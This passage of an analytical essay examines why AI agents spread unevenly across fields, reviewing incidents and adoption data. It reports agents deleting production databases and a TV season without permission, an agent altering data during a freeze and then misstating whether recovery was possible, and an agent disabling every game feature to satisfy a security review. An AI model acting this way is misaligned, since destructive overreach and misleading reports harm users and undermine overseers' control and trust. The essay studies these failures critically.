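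The company and its critics also agree that customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by software took effect at once. A Railway employee explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's deletion on 13 April. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour window to requests from software.

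When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy. Crane presented this as a confession. Replit's agent had similarly written that it "panicked". But a language model generates such explanations afterwards from the text of the conversation, so they can sound right without giving the actual cause. The Replit agent's account of its motives deserves no more trust than its claim about whether Lemkin could restore his data, which was wrong.

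### Security by switching features off

In October, Willison (2026) wrote about Spawn, an online game in which players change the world by typing requests. Jacob Sansbury, who is building it, says that agents running on Claude Fable develop the game almost autonomously. When his company tried using GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review, everything stopped working because the agent had disabled every feature and marked each one to be turned back on after the fixes.

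A test that only counted security holes might have given the agent full marks, because an attacker can't exploit a feature that is off. But the review was presumably meant to produce a game that people could play safely. Full marks could be partly justified, since engineers sometimes switch off a vulnerable feature while they repair it, but they would normally ask before switching off the whole product.

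Sansbury says the company can undo a broken change in 30 seconds, so a mistake like this does much less harm to a game than it would to a bank. Willison had trouble imagining the same approach in software with higher stakes.

### Whose mistake was it?

Most of these failures needed both a mistake by the model and a gap in the system around it.

| Case | Model error | Missing safeguard | Part of reliability that failed |
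|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Bought eggs when asked only to find them | No approval step outside the model | Consistency |
| Replit | Changed data during a freeze, then gave false information about recovery | No separation between development and production | Safety, predictability |
| Grigorev | Swapped the state file and ran a destructive command | No deletion protection, independent backup or careful review | Robustness, safety |
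| PocketOS | Guessed that a deletion would affect only the test copy | Narrow token, delay before deletion | Safety, predictability |
| Spawn | Switched features off instead of repairing them | Possibly a check that the game still worked | None fits well |

The last column is partly guesswork because there is only one run per case. Spawn doesn't fit because it failed on accuracy, if the definition of success includes a working game.

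*The Agent Incident Registry* treats agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which a model's behaviour combines with its credentials and tools. That describes PocketOS well, because either a correct guess or a narrower token would have saved the data. When a failure has two necessary causes, a company can give a truthful account that mentions only the less embarrassing one.

Amazon and some of its employees disagreed about the cause of an outage in December 2025. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), unnamed employees told the *Financial Times* that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The resulting outage affected one AWS service in parts of mainland China for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was a person's mistake in setting up access controls, "not AI", and that any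 developer tool could have caused the same problem. Both accounts may be accurate, since a person could have given the agent too much access and the agent could then have used it badly.

A second dispute followed in March, over an internal Amazon document. CNBC reported that the document had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was removed before a meeting about them (summarised in Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

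The Swedish broadcaster TV4 gave a similar explanation in October 2026, blaming "the human factor" for the reported loss of a finished season of a competition show. Sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an agent with access to a production server had deleted the season weeks before its release. The backup system had failed too, so the editors had to start again from the raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

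### Taking the commands back

In response to the deletion, Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs every command himself, though Claude Code can still help him prepare the plans. He also keeps backups outside Terraform's control and has AWS restore one each night to confirm that it works. Amazon also added a human check by requiring a second engineer to review production access.

These reversals were limited. Later in his post about the deletion, Grigorev mentions that Claude Code helped him update workshop material. Lemkin increased his use of agents. SaaStr now says it has three humans and more than 21 agents, and Lemkin says the agents' value began to compound after the company "got deep into Replit".

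These two users did not give up on agents even after a database was deleted. Like many of the builders Pan and colleagues interviewed, Grigorev limited the agent instead of waiting for a better model. People who did give up may be less likely to write about it, since they have no new method to recommend.

### What four large companies kept

Company success stories have the opposite bias. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) includes executives' accounts of their experience at four companies that ranked near the top of a Fortune list for their use of agents. Two of the four, Adobe and Salesforce, also sell agents.

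Kyndryl, a technology services company, counted its agents during its first year with them. Its chief information officer, Kim Basile, said the count "wasn't telling me the true story", and the company now looks at whole business processes. Salesforce cut back from hundreds of agents to a few with specific expected benefits. "We chased too much all at once," said Andy White, who oversees the company's internal use of its own products. White blamed a lack of focus, which is closer to Gartner's "unclear business value" than to unreliable models.

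Neither Basile nor White knows how many of their company's workflows now involve agents. If the people in charge don't know, large companies must sometimes be guessing when they answer surveys.

The mining company Freeport-McMoRan was more selective from the start. It looked for high-volume, largely manual work with data that suited agents, and it is now introducing agents in about ten areas. The best result so far is in sales invoices, which are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load of material. In six months, the company used agents to process about $500 million in invoices for one product line. Bert Odinet, its chief information officer, reports significant savings and plans to extend the system to other products.

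The $500 million figure measures how much money passed through the system, not how often the invoices were right. If the invoices undercharged customers by 0.1% overall, the company would lose $500,000. Freeport-McMoRan does set separate performance targets for each process. Odinet said the targets were meant to keep the company from fooling itself about its agents.

Adobe rebuilt the help desk for its more than 30,000 employees. Toni Vanwinkle, a vice president there, argued that a company should ask whether an agent helped it sell faster or win a client, not just whether it saved time. Other published figures for Adobe don't meet that standard. *Adobe's CFO is using AI to answer 300,000 emails* (2026) reports that AI halved contract review time and answered more than 300,000 emails in a year, but these figures don't measure the quality of the reviews or answers. Salesforce likewise reports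 that its Employee Agent handled over 300,000 conversations in its first year.

Some of Adobe's agents flag financial results that look unexpectedly strong or weak, according to Fortune (2026). A false alarm does little harm because it takes up only a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a missed warning could do much more.

### Which cases become public

A single case can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened. The PocketOS deletion gives engineers a good reason to check which tokens an agent could find and what those tokens allow. It doesn't show how often agents delete databases, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. If people ran agents a million times a day and one run in ten million destroyed a database, there would still be about 36 cases a year for the press to report.

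*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) gives a better idea of ordinary failures because it covers 20,574 real programming sessions. In about 10% of the problem episodes, the agent went beyond the request, for example by treating a question as permission to change code. Only about 3% involved errors in operating the computer, such as a malformed command or a test run against the wrong target, and the agent corrected a fifth of those itself. These are shares of the problems, not of all sessions, so they don't give a failure rate either. They suggest that the kinds of mistake behind the famous deletions are a fairly small part of what goes wrong.

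Public reports also make it hard to tell whether the agent or the user's request was at fault. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined failures that users had reported on GitHub, but did not try to infer what users had intended because the reports often left out their exact requests. The wording matters because an agent that deletes a folder after a vague request to "clean up" has made a different mistake from one that deletes it after being told to leave it alone.

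Publicity exaggerates some failures. The headline on Nolan's article says that an AI agent destroyed Grigorev's database, but Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault", and the article itself explains his part in it. The Tom's Hardware headline *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* calls the AI rogue but the deletion accidental. Crane's post spread while the data was still missing, so some of its readers probably never learned that Railway had recovered it.

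Other failures get almost no attention. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, but a company may never notice a wrong refund and has little reason to announce one it does notice. Even a report of a deletion can get no replies, as happened with *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post by Railway customer johanstivenrengifo. The customer reports asking Railway's own agent to analyse a connection error. According to the post, the agent deleted the database and the disk that held its data, then set up an empty replacement. Abdelwahab writes that this agent holds destructive changes for the user to review, so the customer may have approved the deletion, or the safeguard may have failed or been added later.

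## Where agents spread first, and the rival explanations

Programmers took up agents much sooner than travel agencies or help desks did. Comparing fields might explain this difference in a way that reports of single failures can't, because companies in every field could buy the same models. Either the models were better at some kinds of work, or the work and the organisations doing it made the difference.

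Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from software that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

Meta announced Muse, a free agent for personal errands, on 8 September (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). People who connect it to their email and bank accounts can ask it to fill out forms, make reservations and pay bills, according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, the best-known figure for agents that handle personal errands.

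| Field | Checking a result | Undoing a mistake | Who bears an error first | Data the agent needs | How far agents have spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Cheap where tests exist | Easy until the code goes live | The programmer | Mostly in one repository | Anthropic: nearly 50% of tool calls |
| Research and search | Cheap for a cited fact, expensive for omissions | Easy until somebody acts on the answer | The reader | Mostly on the public web | Anthropic: at most a few percent of tool calls for business intelligence, the nearest category |
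| Customer service | Expensive, since a wrong reply can look right | Hard once money or a promise has gone out | The customer | Spread over several company systems | Anthropic: at most a few percent of tool calls |
| IT operations | Often quick, since the service recovers or it doesn't | Easy for a restart, hard for a deletion | The company and its customers | Plentiful logs, restricted access | McKinsey's 2026 survey: no more than 12% of organisations scaling agents in IT |
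| Shopping and errands | Easy for the item bought, hard for the better offer missed | Depends on the seller | The user | Private accounts and strangers' websites | CNA: over 10 million Muse accounts |

The middle columns are rough judgements about typical tasks, and the last column mixes figures for tool calls, companies and accounts. Even within Anthropic's data, coding and customer service may be closer than they look, because the data counts tool calls rather than completed jobs. If a coding job takes 100 tool calls and a refund takes five, then 5,000 tool calls in coding make 50 jobs, while 300 in customer service make 60. Anthropic acknowledges that its sampling over-represents work with many steps, such as repeated edits to files.

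Coding still has the best conditions in almost every column, and a test at Google shows how much they help. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an agent that searched unattended for 11 hours for ways to speed up one of Google's programming tools. The code had nearly 17,000 automatic tests, and engineers reviewed the agent's proposals afterwards, shipping two optimisations and rejecting four. A refund agent that was right a third of the time would be useless, but here the four bad ideas took only some time to review, and the two good ones made long sessions about 40% faster to prepare.

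Because coding has so many advantages, the spread of agents there can't show which of them mattered. Easy checking probably made agents more accurate at coding, as well as making their errors easier to catch, because laboratories can train models on any task that software can score.

Errands involve private data, untrusted text and money, so by most of these criteria they should have come last.

### Accounts opened and work delegated

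Part of the answer is that 10 million accounts may represent very little work, since someone who tried Muse once counts the same as someone who lets it pay every bill. OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases, and Fortune reported that the company opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. Wider access is even weaker evidence of delegated work than the number of accounts.

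The tasks people hand over may also be modest. Anthropic had its own model rate the autonomy of each tool call from 1 to 10. Restaurant reservations and minor code changes scored only 3 to 4, because the agent was carrying out a small, well-specified task. Sorting customer service requests scored above 6.

The figures for coding come closer to measuring work. In a later study, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. But hours of use can include time spent correcting the agent. Accepted code changes are better evidence, and Epoch AI examined 7,524 of them in the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It found that on a small but growing share of the days they worked, individual contributors produced changes that would take an experienced developer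 more than 24 hours without AI. However, three AI models supplied those time estimates, and people who build a coding agent are not typical users of one.

Estimates of how much code AI generates also need care, because they don't measure how much work people delegated. AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. The October 2024 figure predates Claude Code, so much of the early share must have come from simpler tools such as autocomplete. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites the 75% figure alongside a survey by the software company Sonar, whose 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

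Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has published something closer to that. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. These findings are compatible because a person can direct a change without writing the code. According to a section heading in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), some parts of AI research are "getting automated, but humans remain involved".

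Where agents spread first also depends on who decides to adopt them. A person who wants Muse to book a table can connect a calendar and start that evening. A company that wants an agent to answer customers may need clean records, access to several systems, a budget and someone's approval. Most of the rival explanations start from this difference, which is unrelated to how often the model is right.

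### Scattered data and unwritten rules

In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) looked at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers and found that getting agents into production often depended on cleaning up data, documenting processes and improving internal software. Tottenham Hotspur, the English football club, spent roughly two years combining customer records and replacing fragmented systems before launching an agent to help fans. The Dutch retailer HEMA built its assistant on a catalogue of its teams and software that it had maintained for years.

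On this account, an agent that fails in a messy company would succeed with the same model if somebody gave it the missing records. Even coding, where most of the material is in one place, offers some support for this. Anthropic classified 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. When the agent stopped by itself, 12% of the time it was to ask for missing credentials or access. Agents presumably lack more context in a company whose refund policy is partly in an old email than they do in coding.

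The company cases are weaker evidence than they appear. Lorica warns that most of the published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. The cases are also all successes, so they don't show how many companies cleaned up their data and failed anyway. And models improved enormously during Tottenham's two years of preparation. An agent launched at the start would have had both bad records and a worse model, so we can't tell from the delay which of these problems the club needed to solve.

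Better models may also shorten data clean-up. Lorica cites the company Lovelace, which reports using AI to cut some data preparation projects from months to days. If that holds up, poor data will become less of an independent obstacle as models improve.

### Connections and permissions

Red Hat, which sells software for running agents, gives the best case for integration as the obstacle. It describes a support agent that passed every test and then failed in three ways in one night:

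1. The agent created a ticket, but the confirmation timed out. The surrounding software assumed that the request had failed and retried it, again and again, until there were 43 tickets and the customers' inboxes had 43 automatic messages.
2. The agent charged $4,000 to the wrong customer. Its login gave it access to many billing accounts because that had been the quickest way to set it up during development.
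3. It told a customer that the company accepted returns for 90 days, when the limit was 30. The customer returned a $280 product on day 47, and the company honoured the promise.

A better model would not have prevented the duplicate tickets. Engineers have long prevented such duplicates by giving each request a unique label, so that the receiving system ignores a repeat. But Red Hat's conclusion that "the agent was fine" is too strong, because the model chose the wrong account and invented the return policy. Narrower permissions would have blocked the wrong charge, but a more accurate model would have made both errors less likely.

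If missing infrastructure is the main obstacle, a company that builds it once should be able to move many stalled projects forward with the models it already had. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, found that 88% of its AI proofs of concept had never reached widespread deployment, so it built a shared platform for developing and running agents. Lorica doesn't report the deployment rate after the platform was built, so the case is better evidence of the problem than of the platform's effect. At the financial services firm MRH Trowe, about 400 employees gained access to a shared agent platform in its first month of production, which is quick, but the figure again measures access rather than use.

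### Running costs

An agent costs more to run than a chatbot partly because the model receives all the text so far at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for), a run of n steps processes 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens, which is 210,000 for 20 steps and about 5 million for 100. Five times as many steps therefore cost about 24 times as much, before the discount that providers usually give on text the model has already processed.

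Running cost doesn't appear to have been the main obstacle. If it had been, long tasks would have been the last to attract agents, and price cuts would have started each new wave of use. But coding agents spread even though they take many steps and reread large files, because an hour of a programmer's time costs far more than most runs. At MRH Trowe, the reported cost was about $14 per user for the month, far less than a salary.

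Cost matters more when each task is worth little. Few people would pay $2 to have an agent compare egg prices, and Muse grew quickly at first partly because Meta offers it for free. For most companies, the larger expense is probably paying someone to check the agent's work, which depends on how often the agent is wrong.

### Who looks after the agent

A company also needs somebody to maintain an agent after launch. The support department knows what a good answer looks like, the engineers control the tools, and the legal department wrote the return policy. If none of them is responsible for the agent, nobody updates its instructions when the return window changes.

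The ride-hailing company Lyft explicitly divides the work of building agents. Staff who review support tickets write the instructions for agents that handle simpler issues. Engineers supply the tools and safeguards and review those instructions before release, while data scientists run the evaluations. At Grand Isle Shipyard, by contrast, an operations executive with no IT background built about 20 agents for fleet safety and compliance. Both companies put their agents into use, so clear ownership doesn't seem to require a particular structure.

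The ownership explanation fits the order in which fields adopted agents. A programmer who uses a coding agent also checks its work and knows what the result should be. But there is little evidence that unclear ownership stopped projects in other fields. Lorica's examples are companies that solved the problem, and nobody has compared them with similar companies that didn't.

### Who answers for a mistake

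Willison objects to the idea of agents as replacement staff because a person can take responsibility for an action and learn from a mistake, and software can't. He writes that it makes no sense to put an agent on a performance improvement plan. He cites a 1979 IBM training slide that says "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision.

If this is what holds companies back, we would expect them to keep a person in charge even where the agent is more accurate. Many deployments do look like that. Lorica reports that agents at Duke Energy coordinate the simulations used to plan the electricity grid, but engineers check the output and decide what to do. DBS Bank links 70 to 80 specialised agents to help draft credit memos, and its staff are responsible for the final analysis. In Anthropic's sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the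 loop in some way.

But a company worried only about errors would do the same, so these arrangements fit both explanations. A better test is whether companies still require human approval when software is more careful than people. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked many more dangerous commands than its paid testers did, and Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code, so software that nobody can discipline now approves actions that people used to approve.

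In that case the programmer and the employer remained responsible, just as Air Canada remained liable for its chatbot. Companies already run many machines that can't be held accountable, and they manage by making an owner or an insurer answer for the damage. That works if somebody can estimate how often the machine will fail and how badly. Such estimates are still poor for agents, so much of the accountability problem is a problem of measuring reliability. The rest concerns decisions for which the law or the customer requires a human being, and better accuracy alone won't remove that requirement.

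### The ordinary delay

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped run the Princeton reliability tests, offer a broader explanation. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a technology affects the economy only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can adapt to it. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work, which took decades.

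The software industry shows a similar pattern over a much shorter period. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, writes that agents shifted the bottleneck "from writing code to reviewing and integrating it". After working with an agent for days, Boonstra had one enormous set of changes that somebody had to review.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that large gains in writing code shrank by the time they reached releases. Across four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't rise. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means one is a poor replacement for the other.

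A standard formula shows how strong that limit is. With an elasticity of 0.25 and both inputs counting equally at the start, output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is AI's contribution and H is human effort. Doubling A raises output by 21%, but making A a thousand times larger raises it by only 26%, because human effort then limits output. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, but with any weights, a low elasticity caps what better agents can add while people work as before.

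This explains slow benefits better than slow adoption. Programmers adopted coding agents quickly even though the gains were lost at later stages of the work. Review is also a bottleneck partly because agents make mistakes. If they made mistakes as rarely as a compiler (the software that translates code into a form computers can run), nobody would read every line of their output.

### What happens when the model improves

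If unreliability were the only thing holding agents back, each better model should quickly allow a batch of waiting projects to reach production. The winter of 2025–26 looks like an example. Karpathy thought coding agents had crossed a threshold in December, and Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

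From October to January, however, the longest one in a thousand of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic found that the growth was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out. It concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more independence than people give them.

Experience also seems to matter. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, so they were still paying attention but had moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong.

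Anthropic's data suggest an overhang but can't establish its size. The typical stretch of work stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, so the trend describes a few extreme users. The longest stretches have shortened somewhat since mid-January, perhaps because many new users arrived. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was an unusual user to begin with, and the models were improving while these people gained experience. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers believe they could safely trust it more.

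Still, model quality alone doesn't easily explain smooth growth. Even after an agent is good enough, people need time to discover what it does well. That delay is about reliability, but a new model doesn't remove it and may restart it.

### The same model in different companies

If the way companies are organised were the main thing holding agents back, the same model should succeed in one company and stall in another. McKinsey's surveys fit this fairly well. Between 2025 and 2026, agents spread among large organisations but hardly at all among smaller ones, although both could buy the same models. Large organisations try more projects, which helps explain their lead, but if better models were enough to spread agents, use should have grown among smaller organisations too.

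Google's 2025 DORA report on software development gives similar evidence. As summarised by Sev (2026) in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, it found that AI increased both how much software teams delivered and how unstable their releases were. Companies with good internal platforms gained more. Making small changes and having reliable ways to undo them protected teams from the instability. These are patterns among companies that differ in many ways, so well-run companies may simply be better at using any tool. The findings also cover all AI assistance, not just agents.

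Nobody seems to have given the same agent to a group of similar companies, cleaned up the data in half of them and compared the results. Without such an experiment, the explanations are hard to separate because they describe some of the same failures.

Suppose a shop's refund agent gets 20 of 100 requests wrong. In 12 it couldn't find the customer's order, in five it misread the policy, and in three the payment service timed out. A test of accuracy would count all 20 as the agent's errors, while an audit of the company would attribute 15 to data and integration. A better model might fix the five misreadings, and also detect most of the missing orders and pass them to staff. Better records would fix the 12 without a new model. Either change would make the agent more reliable, so the shop could check fewer refunds.

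Both explanations also involve checking. The time an agent saves depends on its success rate and on how long its work takes to check, so a company with good tests can use an agent that would be a waste of money elsewhere. Lyft's engineers share evaluation across all their agents, which spreads out the work of checking. They also found a limit to control, since an agent with too rigid a script can't handle a situation nobody foresaw. Lyft therefore sends fraud and safety cases to people but gives the agent some freedom in how it handles the rest.

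### Slow compared with what?

Compared with earlier technologies, agents have hardly been slow. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, nearly two decades after the first central power stations. They took about another two decades to reach half. AI's share of new code at Google rose from a quarter to three quarters in 18 months. Claude Code was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year within ten months of its release.

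Some of that speed is unsurprising, because a programmer can install an agent in minutes, whereas a factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild the shop floor. Google is also close to an ideal customer because it has its own models, thorough tests and thousands of engineers. The adoption of agents looks less remarkable when compared with that of other software. Threads, Meta's social network, reached 100 million users in five days, while The Information put Muse's first-week usage at just over 500,000 people. That comparison is imperfect, however, because joining Threads doesn't involve giving a program access to a bank account.

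Most people who called agents slow were comparing them with forecasts, such as Altman's suggestion that the first agents might join the workforce in 2025. A technology can spread faster than electricity did and still miss such a forecast by years. David's figures also measure how much of the factories' work motors did. Counting accounts and subscribers would have made electrification look faster too, because many owners bought a motor long before they reorganised anything around it.
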